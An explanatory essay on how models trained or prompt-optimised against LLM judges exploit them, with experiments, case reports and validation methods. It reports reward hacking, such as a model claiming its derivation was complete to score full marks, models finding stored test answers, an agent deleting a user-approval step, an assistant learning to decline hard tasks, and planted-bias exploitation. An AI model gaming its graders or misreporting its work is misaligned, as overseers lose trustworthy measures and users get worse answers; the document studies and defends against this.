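Reinforcement learning uses the judge's score to change the task model itself. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to one question, the judge scores them, and a program compares each score with the group's average. The program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. If the model writes three answers like A and one like B, and the judge gives them 6, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.75. The program therefore makes answers like B more probable and answers like A less probable, without anyone having to think of an instruction that asks for headings and checklists.

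Training usually optimises for the judge's score far more heavily than a prompt search does. Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical questions five times, generating 16 answers to each question each time, so their judge scored about a million answers in a single run. Researchers who train models this way also tend to check progress at regular intervals with a measure not used in training. Most of the prompt experiments lacked such a record, so training runs show more clearly when the score stops reflecting the quality of the answers.

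### Credit for things the answer does not do

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with a weighted rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, in the others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded samples of the answers, but its grades were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

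| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit in medicine eventually went to criteria that, according to the panel, the answers did not meet. When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

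These are shares of new credits only. Once a model runs out of real improvements, the share can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, so a second measure is needed, such as the model's HealthBench score. With the weak judge, that score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at the end. The model trained with the weak judge therefore lost about a fifth of its gain, but was still better than before training. The weak judge's own scores did not reveal this decline, because they kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it.

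It is less certain that the strong judge's remaining errors are really errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical experts' verdicts on older models' answers, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. When the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits, the panel may well be right, since all three of its members have to agree. Individually, though, its members matched the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B did.

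The researchers also had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge credited it when the answer met only some of them. For example, if a rubric for the memory question included "Identifies the timestamp in the key as the cause and explains why the dictionary grows", a judge could credit an answer that explains the growth but never mentions the timestamp. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts should help with either judge.

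### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong things if the rubric omits them. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge. With the rubric in front of them, the panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

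| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of layout, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of the second kind that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The developer's five-criterion rubric for the memory question has the same imbalance, with 13 of its 15 points for including something, and answer B got full marks on it.

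Rubrics of this kind are easier to write, because it is possible to list all the facts that belong in an answer but not all the mistakes it could contain. On a given question, answers that met more of the "include" criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

The 78.4% may overstate the damage. The panel's instructions for grading without the rubric were to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. No physician compared the two models' answers. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's answers grew much less and its overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. But a difference in the judges' competence can't explain the reversal, because the same three models gave both verdicts.

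### Biases planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to find out which ones a model exploits, and when. In CHERRL, their test environment, one judge gives an ordinary score and another adds 0.5 if it detects a particular feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of questions, in eight runs.

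The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could tell when exploitation began. They looked for the point where the bonus noticeably inflated the score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They then tested the models on HealthBench or on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Training questions | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Test score afterwards |
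|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Blessings | Not during the run | – |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |
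| Health | Fixed format | Not during the run | – |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. On the instruction questions, all three models that exploited a bias ended up scoring lower than the untrained model. On the health questions, the models that learned to add blessings or favoured words improved a little, but less than the model trained without a planted bias. Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most harm on both sets of questions.

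A general benchmark might not have revealed any of this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the model trained without a planted bias.

Wang and colleagues link the timing to how often each feature occurred in successful answers during the first 60 steps. They divided each feature's odds of appearing in a successful answer by its odds of appearing in an unsuccessful one. For self-praise, this ratio was 0.53 and 0.57, so it was less common in successful answers. For the favoured words and the blessings, it was between 0.91 and 1.09. When training rewards successful answers, features that accompany them also become more common, which gives the model more chances to receive the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this rule, but if it holds, a preference for length or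 headings would be among the first biases a model exploits, because good technical answers are often long and divided by headings.

### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou's experiments use questions with known answers, so they don't need to find a trustworthy reference. He had Qwen3-4B solve school mathematics problems and judge its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. A program paired solutions that the judge accepted with ones it rejected, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. The program did this twice, with 128 questions each time.

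On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct went from 0.21 to 0.20, leaving a judge–truth gap of 0.74. A control run rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same. The judge's acceptance rate showed no extra inflation and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from the training method.

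Zhou left a lot of room for error by making the model answer without working through the problem first, which is why its accuracy was so low. When he allowed full reasoning, accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. The effect also varied between runs that differed only in random seed. With Gemma-3-12B as both task model and judge, three of the five runs inflated the judge's verdicts.

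The new wrong answers also convinced other judges. Zhou had these models grade the same answers without any further training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

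A developer who used Qwen3-14B as a held-out judge would have seen its score rise too, and might have taken that as confirmation that the answers had improved. Training directly on the three-model panel made the problem worse. Accuracy didn't change, but the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

**Committing to an answer first.** The judge could have caught most of these errors, since it solved 93% of the problems when it worked on them itself. Telling it to solve each problem before scoring helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing, and counted a solution as accepted only if its result matched the judge's. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

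Suppose the right answer is 42 and the solution being judged arrives at 48. A judge that reads the solution while checking it may follow the same plausible steps and accept 48. If the judge has already written down 42, the solution fails because the answers don't match. Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge reaching its own answer first, but the stricter prompt also replaced the judge's own verdict with a simple match, which could explain some of the improvement.

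He also tried a more thorough version as the training reward, in which the judge never saw the solution and a program compared the results. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed flat.

### Errors that spread to new questions

A judge's mistake on a training question does little harm if it affects only that question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, investigated which mistakes also affect a model's answers to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. They used both real judges and artificial graders with errors of a known type. A reply earned 1 if the grader accepted it, 0 if it was rejected, and 0.5 if it was "I don't know". They measured each error's effect on the training questions and on new ones.

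| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

The model can memorise that a particular wrong answer earns a point, but this doesn't help it with other questions. It can apply a preference for long answers to every question. It can also recognise a type of question and learn that answering it doesn't improve its score.

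The clearest case concerns the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama-3.1-8B could correctly name 187 of these capitals, none of which appeared in its training questions. It was trained on twelve others that it could also answer correctly, but a judge with a strict pass mark rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions. When the researchers blocked that reply, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not removed the knowledge.

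Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by copying a judge's verdicts, at a more moderate pass mark, and changing only those on the twelve answers, which left the other 738 training questions the same. The model refused 5% of the questions about former capitals that it could answer correctly when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

The usual summary figures did not show the loss. Models trained by the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions. Models trained with random rejections that made them refuse as often overall as the first group withheld 26.6. The totals were similar even though one group had lost most of a category.

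Grading by majority vote of five judges did not help either, and the two models refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. The judges came from different organisations but doubted the same answers. Graders that knew the answers caused almost none of this refusal. Models trained with the answer key, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or with a judge that could see the reference answer refused at most 2%.

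These were short answers with an explicit option to decline, and Yue and Vance could not establish whether blind spots spread the same way in longer writing. They tried once, on a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so there was no blind spot to track.

### How much the remedies helped

A stronger judge reduced the harm in every comparison that Mahmoud and colleagues made. When they compared all four main runs without the rubric, they found that with the stronger judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But even in science, the model trained with the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

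**Dropping criteria at random.** *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each one at every training step. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary then earns its point only some of the time. At each step, the judge scores all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The independent scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the independent one.

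| | Best score during training | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score with dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Stopping the full-rubric run at its best point would have given a science score of 67.5, ten points above dropout's late average. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between dropout rates mean little.

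Deciding when to stop training requires a measure that the training has not corrupted. Mahmoud and colleagues propose one that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It still depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

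**Repairing the rubric before training.** A language model can also look for omissions in a rubric by trying to write bad answers that earn full marks. The method in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for several rounds and revises the rubric each time a bad answer succeeds. In one example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France earned full marks under the original rubric even though it also placed the city in Asia. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. On the memory question, the method could add the missing criteria about the timestamp, but only if the model that reviews the bad answers identifies adjusting the garbage collector as a fix that won't work.

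In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a model that earned marks by claiming it had done the work. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, the model said that the derivation was complete and that its response met the rubric's criteria. It scored 1.000, while another model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the boastful model's answers. The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit for mere claims. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of the other model, which they had prepared differently for reinforcement learning, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Only 1.7% of that model's answers had been flagged and regraded, so the small drop doesn't show how the stricter instructions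 would affect ordinary answers.

Unusually, the boastful model was trained before reinforcement learning to imitate answers from a larger model, which was given the rubric and instructed to maximise the score. In a separate run without those instructions, the model still fell short of real answers, this time by earning credit for outlines. Regrading takes little effort and would catch an engineer's assistant that falsely claims to have tested its fix, but it has to target a trick somebody already suspects. It would not help with answer B's wrong diagnosis.

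**Training without a judge.** Yue and Vance replaced the judge with the model's own majority vote. Before training, the model answered each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agreed, training treated that answer as correct. On new questions, the resulting models scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals. The method did worse when a model was confidently wrong, so the threshold needs checking against some known answers. The method also needs answers short enough to be compared for agreement.

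### What a prompt search could reproduce

Zhou's experiment with best-of-*n* selection is the closest of these to a prompt search, because it changes no weights. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and picked the one it judged best. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% for a single attempt to 29%. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, so a judge's errors can inflate its score through selection alone.

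On the same programs, Llama-3.1-8B understated the pass rate of those it picked by 11 points with a strict judge prompt and overstated it by 72 with a lenient one. Having the judge commit to its own answer first reduced the gap between judged and actual pass rates from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A developer can use this technique in a prompt search without any training, provided the judge can solve most of the problems.

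When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to praise itself, it complied 95% of the time, whereas their training runs took at least 460 steps to start exploiting the same bias. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric into the untrained model's prompt, the panel's average score in medicine was 0.75. Training under the weak judge without the rubric in the prompt never raised that average above 0.38. A fixed task prompt can't include every question's rubric, but it can include requests that recur in many rubrics, such as adding a disclaimer or dividing the answer into sections. The number of training steps before exploitation began in CHERRL therefore doesn't indicate how many rounds of prompt search are safe.

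Yue and Vance's distinction should matter even more for prompts than for training. A short task prompt can hold few individual answers, but it can easily make replies longer or discourage a kind of answer. It can therefore exploit only the judge's errors about form and about types of question.

Other results depend more on changing the model's weights. The long decline after a peak came from hundreds of further updates, each building on the last, whereas a prompt search may run for only six rounds. Rubric dropout is also untested on prompts. A search that used it would have to score every prompt in a round on the same criteria, because otherwise a prompt could win by being scored on easier ones.

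Most of the trained models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies trained a leading commercial model. The more accurate a task model is, the less a judge can overstate its accuracy, but false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study were no less common at 32 billion parameters.

The evidence is strongest where answers were checked against something other than another model's opinion. Zhou checked final answers against known results and ran the programs against tests. Yue and Vance used answer keys, plus an audit by Claude Sonnet of answers that the keys might have rejected unfairly. Human annotators agreed with that audit on 93% of the items they could settle. By contrast, the estimates of false credit, the ratings without a rubric and the late decline in the dropout study all come from language models. The real loss of quality could be larger than these results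 suggest if those models share a preference with the training judge, or smaller if they penalise long answers more than a specialist would.

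## Case reports from working optimisation loops

Engineers who run optimisation loops on their own products find failures that nobody planted. Wahi used ten sets of test cases for his loops, nine covering contracts and compliance questions and one covering code. He catalogued eleven ways the scores went wrong. In three cases, he traced the fault from its cause to the prompt that the loop selected because of it.

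### From a scoring fault to a winning prompt

In the compliance tests, the task model read a contract clause, decided whether it broke the rules, quoted the offending text and explained its decision. An LLM judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser rewrote the task prompt to make every explanation begin with a stock opening full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model identified defects no more precisely than before.

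The size of that jump is uncertain. Each compliance suite had at most 19 cases, so 23.1% can only be 3 of 13, and 80.0% can only be 4 of 5, 8 of 10 or 12 of 15. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the two rates come from different numbers of explanations. He also describes the same kind of judge failing a correct explanation that lacked a standard phrase, so the first rate may have been too low, and some of the explanations that passed under the new prompt may have deserved to pass all along.

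A preference for particular words can also spread through training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The mentions then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI does not say whether an LLM judge produced the reward.

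Wahi's second incident happened in an early version of the code loop, where the prompt being optimised was a judge prompt. The loop was meant to bring the judge's 1-to-5 grades closer to a set of reference grades. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any grades, and the program that read its output recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the reference grades, on average, than the original judge's 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the prompt without a rubric. A person later caught the mistake.

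The third incident began with a program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement without mandatory tax clauses got the compliant label this way. The task model correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the task prompt, which improved the score but made the model worse at the task.

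### Which failures a better judge would have prevented

Only the first of these incidents resulted from an error in the judge. The table groups them, along with some other failures in Wahi's catalogue, by which part of the scoring procedure was wrong.

| Failure | Source | Would a better judge have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words earned a pass | Judge | Yes |
| A correct explanation failed for lacking a standard phrase | Judge | Yes |
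| A stray semicolon outranked an illegal three-year term | Judge | Yes |
| Missing grades became 3s | Software | No |
| Correct answers in a new format crashed the scoring program | Software | No |
| Correct but shortened quotations failed an overlap rule | Software | Only by replacing the rule |
| A violation carried a compliant label | Label | Probably not |
| A reference answer called a full stop a violation | Label | No |

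The overlap rule divided the number of words that two quotations shared by the number of words that appeared in either, and required a result of at least 0.5. If a reviewer highlighted 40 different words and the model quoted only the 16 that mattered, the result was 0.4 and the quotation failed.

A more accurate judge would not have protected the tax rules if it was instructed to apply the label, because it would still have applied the wrong one. A judge allowed to dispute labels might have detected that the label contradicted the reviewer's comment, but its own mistakes would then have mattered more. Rewording a judge's prompt does not always improve the judge either, as the failed rubric edits for the code judge showed.

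A simple way to deal with missing grades is to penalise them. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes a judge that rates search results at Dropbox. Wang and Meyerzon optimised its prompt against human ratings and counted any unreadable reply as completely wrong, so a prompt that produced no grades would have got the worst possible score. The rule also meant that fixing the format improved a prompt's score. With a small model as the judge, 358 of 856 replies were unreadable under the original prompt and 9 under the optimised one.

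Some failures don't involve a judge. Langfuse's *We Used Autoresearch on Our AI Skill* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrote the instructions for one of the company's own AI tools. The tool moves prompts from a program's code into Langfuse's product. Fixed code checks produced most of the score, which rose from 0.35 to 0.824 in 14 experiments. The largest gain came from deleting the step in which the user approves the plan. The tool had been stopping at that step because the tests had no user to give approval. The agent also deleted two features that none of the six test programs used.

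The tests did not resemble real use, so a better judge would not have helped. Langfuse's engineers read every change and kept only some. One change they valued was an instruction to list all the prompts before editing any code, which made results on the largest test program much steadier.

### Checks that can overrule a model

Wahi responded to his failures by dividing up the work. One model diagnoses failed cases, a second drafts an edit to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the draft. None of them can change the prompt. A coordinating agent does that, and only after the draft has passed a set of fixed checks. The checks reject an edit that:

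- changes more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosis calls for restructuring
- adds more than one example
- tells the task model to open files, search or run commands
- breaks the prompt's declared output format.

If a check fails, the edit is rejected even if the Teacher approved it. If everything passes, the coordinating agent applies the edit, runs the training cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

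Examples have the strictest limit because copying a test case into the prompt is the quickest way to memorise it. Each new example must use placeholders for names and dates and express the pattern in new words, and the Teacher checks for strings of about ten or more words copied from a training case. Wang and Meyerzon saw such copying in their own system, where the optimiser put usernames and whole phrases from training documents into the prompt. The optimiser also changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4, so they had to forbid changes to the scale.

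For suites of at least 20 cases, the agent also sets aside a frozen test set before the search begins. The models that write and review edits never see these cases, and the agent reads only the overall pass rate on them. Some task models had found stored answers to the tests, so Wahi removed their access to files and added cases that a model could pass only by cheating.

Over roughly fifty rounds of optimisation, he logged 13 rejections and reversals:

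| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the task model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| The task model passed an impossible case | 1 |

The total overstates what the fixed checks caught. The Teacher had approved all six of the edits that lowered the pass rate, and only a new test run revealed the drop. The worst edit cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Both rejections for too many examples occurred because the shared instructions allowed three examples but the check allowed one. Wahi reports that the loop promoted the prompt with the placeholder and a person caught it, so that case should not be in the table.

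The safeguards would probably also have allowed the instruction to open every explanation with the favoured words. It is a short edit that adds no examples and does not change the output format. The frozen test set would not have exposed the problem, because the same judge would have rewarded those words there too. The safeguards could also have allowed the deletion of the tax rules if the faulty program had labelled the test cases as well.

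The Teacher might have rejected either edit, but it is another LLM judge. After a rejection, the drafting model gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections, so it may learn what the Teacher accepts instead of what works. Wahi acknowledges this risk.

His only sizeable test of whether gains carry over to new cases used 100 contract-editing tasks, 81 for training and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training tasks and 10.5 points on the held-out tasks. This means nine more training tasks passed but only two more held-out tasks, and he found that repeating an unchanged test typically moved the result by up to one task. The similar gains are some evidence that the prompt was not just fitted to the training tasks. But an LLM judge scored both groups, so a bias in the judge could have raised both rates. None of the safeguards rejected anything during this run,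 so the run is not evidence that they helped.

### A judge exploited by accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure in a project that trained models to decline unanswerable questions. The project combined four models with four mixtures of training rewards, for 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered questions that require several facts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer.

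A sudden jump gave the problem away. After about 400 training steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, climbed from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs did anything similar. Su suspected a trick because the rise was so abrupt, and searched the answers to a fixed sample of 150 questions for the correct ones. GPT-4o had marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. (Su does not explain why the judge's figure for this sample is so far below 95%.)

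Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. The average was 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the judge was making the same mistakes each time. After training, the model's answers had headings, bullet points and invented sections labelled "Key context".

To test whether layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Layout probably accounts for part of the inflation, but 17.3% is well short of 31.3%, and the invented context adds content as well as layout. GPT-4o may also have corrected some facts while reformatting, and Su reports no check for that.

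Su replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing. The behaviour has not returned in many later runs with other settings. This is weak evidence that the new prompt solved the problem, because the old one had failed in only one of 16 runs. At that rate, another 16 runs with the old prompt would have a 36% chance of showing no failures. Repeating the failed run several times with each prompt would have been a better test.

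Careful calibration of the judges doesn't rule out such tricks. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the company raised its judges' agreement with human graders from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.61 before training Sidekick, its assistant for shop owners. Agreement between the human graders was 0.69. The model still learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks. When asked for customers whose status was "enabled", it searched for a customer tag with that word instead of checking the account status.

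Shopify's engineers had to repair both the judges and the programs that checked syntax. The judges' average correlation with human graders then rose from 0.66 to 0.75. Conversations with the trained assistant recovered to the quality of those with a version trained only on example answers.

### How often loops fail, and why

These reports can't establish a failure rate, because engineers write about the incidents that surprised them and seldom about loops that improved a prompt without trouble. Wahi warns against inferring frequencies from his catalogue. He is its only author, he used one family of models, he ran most tests only once, and most of his suites had fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders also can't rerun his systems. The Dropbox and Langfuse reports make it less likely that his problems were specific to his software, although those teams also chose what to publish.

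A controlled experiment shows that an incident like this can easily suggest the wrong cause. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested the idea that a search weakens whatever the score leaves out, as it seemed to at Langfuse. They fixed their hypotheses and measures in advance, ran three optimisers on three tasks, and did all the scoring with ordinary code. On questions that require several facts, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points. The prompt also required the model to cite its sources, but the score ignored this, and the share of answers that broke this rule rose by 11 to 42 points.

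Han and Kim examined the failures and found that 98.4% of the new citation violations were replies with no readable answer. Without that check, it could have looked as if the model had stopped citing its sources. The optimised prompts made the model reason at length before answering, and a 200-token limit cut it off. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the extra violations disappeared and accuracy rose further. The optimisers had almost never deleted the requirements, whose key phrases survived in 61 of 63 cases.

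Wahi's three main incidents are better supported than that first reading, because in each one the cause was visible in a prompt, a program or a label. His evidence for the safeguards is weaker, because he didn't compare his loop with one that lacked them. Han and Kim did make that kind of comparison for their own strict safeguard, which rejected any new prompt that broke more of the unscored requirements than the original did. On the questions requiring several facts, the safeguard kept the original prompt in all nine searches, so the whole gain in accuracy was lost. Wahi's log of 13 rejected edits doesn't show how many would have improved the prompt.

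## How to validate a score that will be optimised

The most direct test of an optimised prompt is to have experts grade answers from before and after the search without knowing which are which. The experts do most of their work at the end, but the developer has to prepare for it before the search begins:

1. Define what counts as a good answer for the intended use.
2. Have experts grade some ordinary answers, and compare the judge's scores with their grades.
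3. Test the judge on pairs of answers that differ in one known respect.
4. Fix a baseline prompt and set aside questions that the search will not use.
5. Run the search.
6. Have experts grade a random sample of old and new answers to the questions set aside.

A judge that fails step 2 or 3 should not guide a search. Even one that passes both can select a bad prompt, because the search may produce a kind of answer that was rare in the earlier tests.

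### Preparing the comparison

For the engineer's assistant, a good answer might be one that stops the crash without causing another fault. An expert can say yes or no to that, and sometimes check by running the code. Clarity should have its own grade, so that a tidy layout can't make up for a wrong diagnosis.

Chehbouni and colleagues describe the problems that arise when researchers don't define precisely what a score measures. In SummEval, a popular set of graded summaries, annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each one's fluency from 1 to 5. Researchers who later used these ratings to validate LLM judges had the judges score single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or pick the better of two. One team didn't define fluency for its judge. A correlation between such scores and the annotators' ratings is hard to interpret because the judges and the annotators were given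 different tasks.

Two experts should grade some of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores or each other's grades. If they disagree on whether the fix would work in a third of the answers, the developer should improve the definition of a working fix before calibrating a judge against their grades. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends combining human grades with a judge's only where people would substantially agree with one another, which usually means a kappa above 0.6. The developer also needs to test the judge prompt on different answers from those used to revise it. According to Arawjo, even informal revision, such as reading a few disagreements and adjusting the wording, is a reason to test on new answers.

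The paired tests can use edits like the four versions of the memory answer. For a quick estimate of the risk, Zhou multiplies the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of the task model's answers that are wrong. This gives the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which was 0.9% in the fire-safety study and about 51% for Zhou's 4-billion-parameter model before training. In his experiments, inflation was generally greater in settings where this share was higher. However, a strict judge is not necessarily safe. Of three judges, the one that accepted the smallest share of wrong answers before training (44%) accepted the largest share afterwards (93%).

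The baseline should be the best prompt the developer would otherwise use. If half an hour of editing by hand would raise accuracy from 70% to 74%, a search that reaches 75% has added one point, not five. The developer should also hold constant the versions of both models, the output limit and the program that reads the verdicts, since a change in any of them could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

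### Why one calibration is not enough

It is tempting to skip the final grading by measuring the judge's error rates once and correcting all later scores for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests. It requires the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it rejects:

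corrected accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In Chae and colleagues' fire-safety study, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. Its pass rate of 62.1% becomes (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.72, the same as the human raters' figure. (It has to match, because the error rates come from the same answers.)

Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes wrong answers more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 3.2%. The table applies the old error rates to the new pass rate, first with accuracy unchanged and then with accuracy down to 65%.

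| | Before the search | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72.0% | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3.2% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Judge's pass rate | 62.1% | 69.6% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy after the old correction | 72.0% | 81.2% | 76.5% |

When accuracy is unchanged, the raw pass rate rises by 7.5 points and the corrected figure by 9.2. The correction enlarges this false gain because it divides every change in the pass rate by 0.818. Even when accuracy falls by 7 points, the corrected figure rises by 4.5 points.

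Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption is often reasonable for a new batch of ordinary answers from the same source, but a prompt search can violate it by making wrong answers more convincing.

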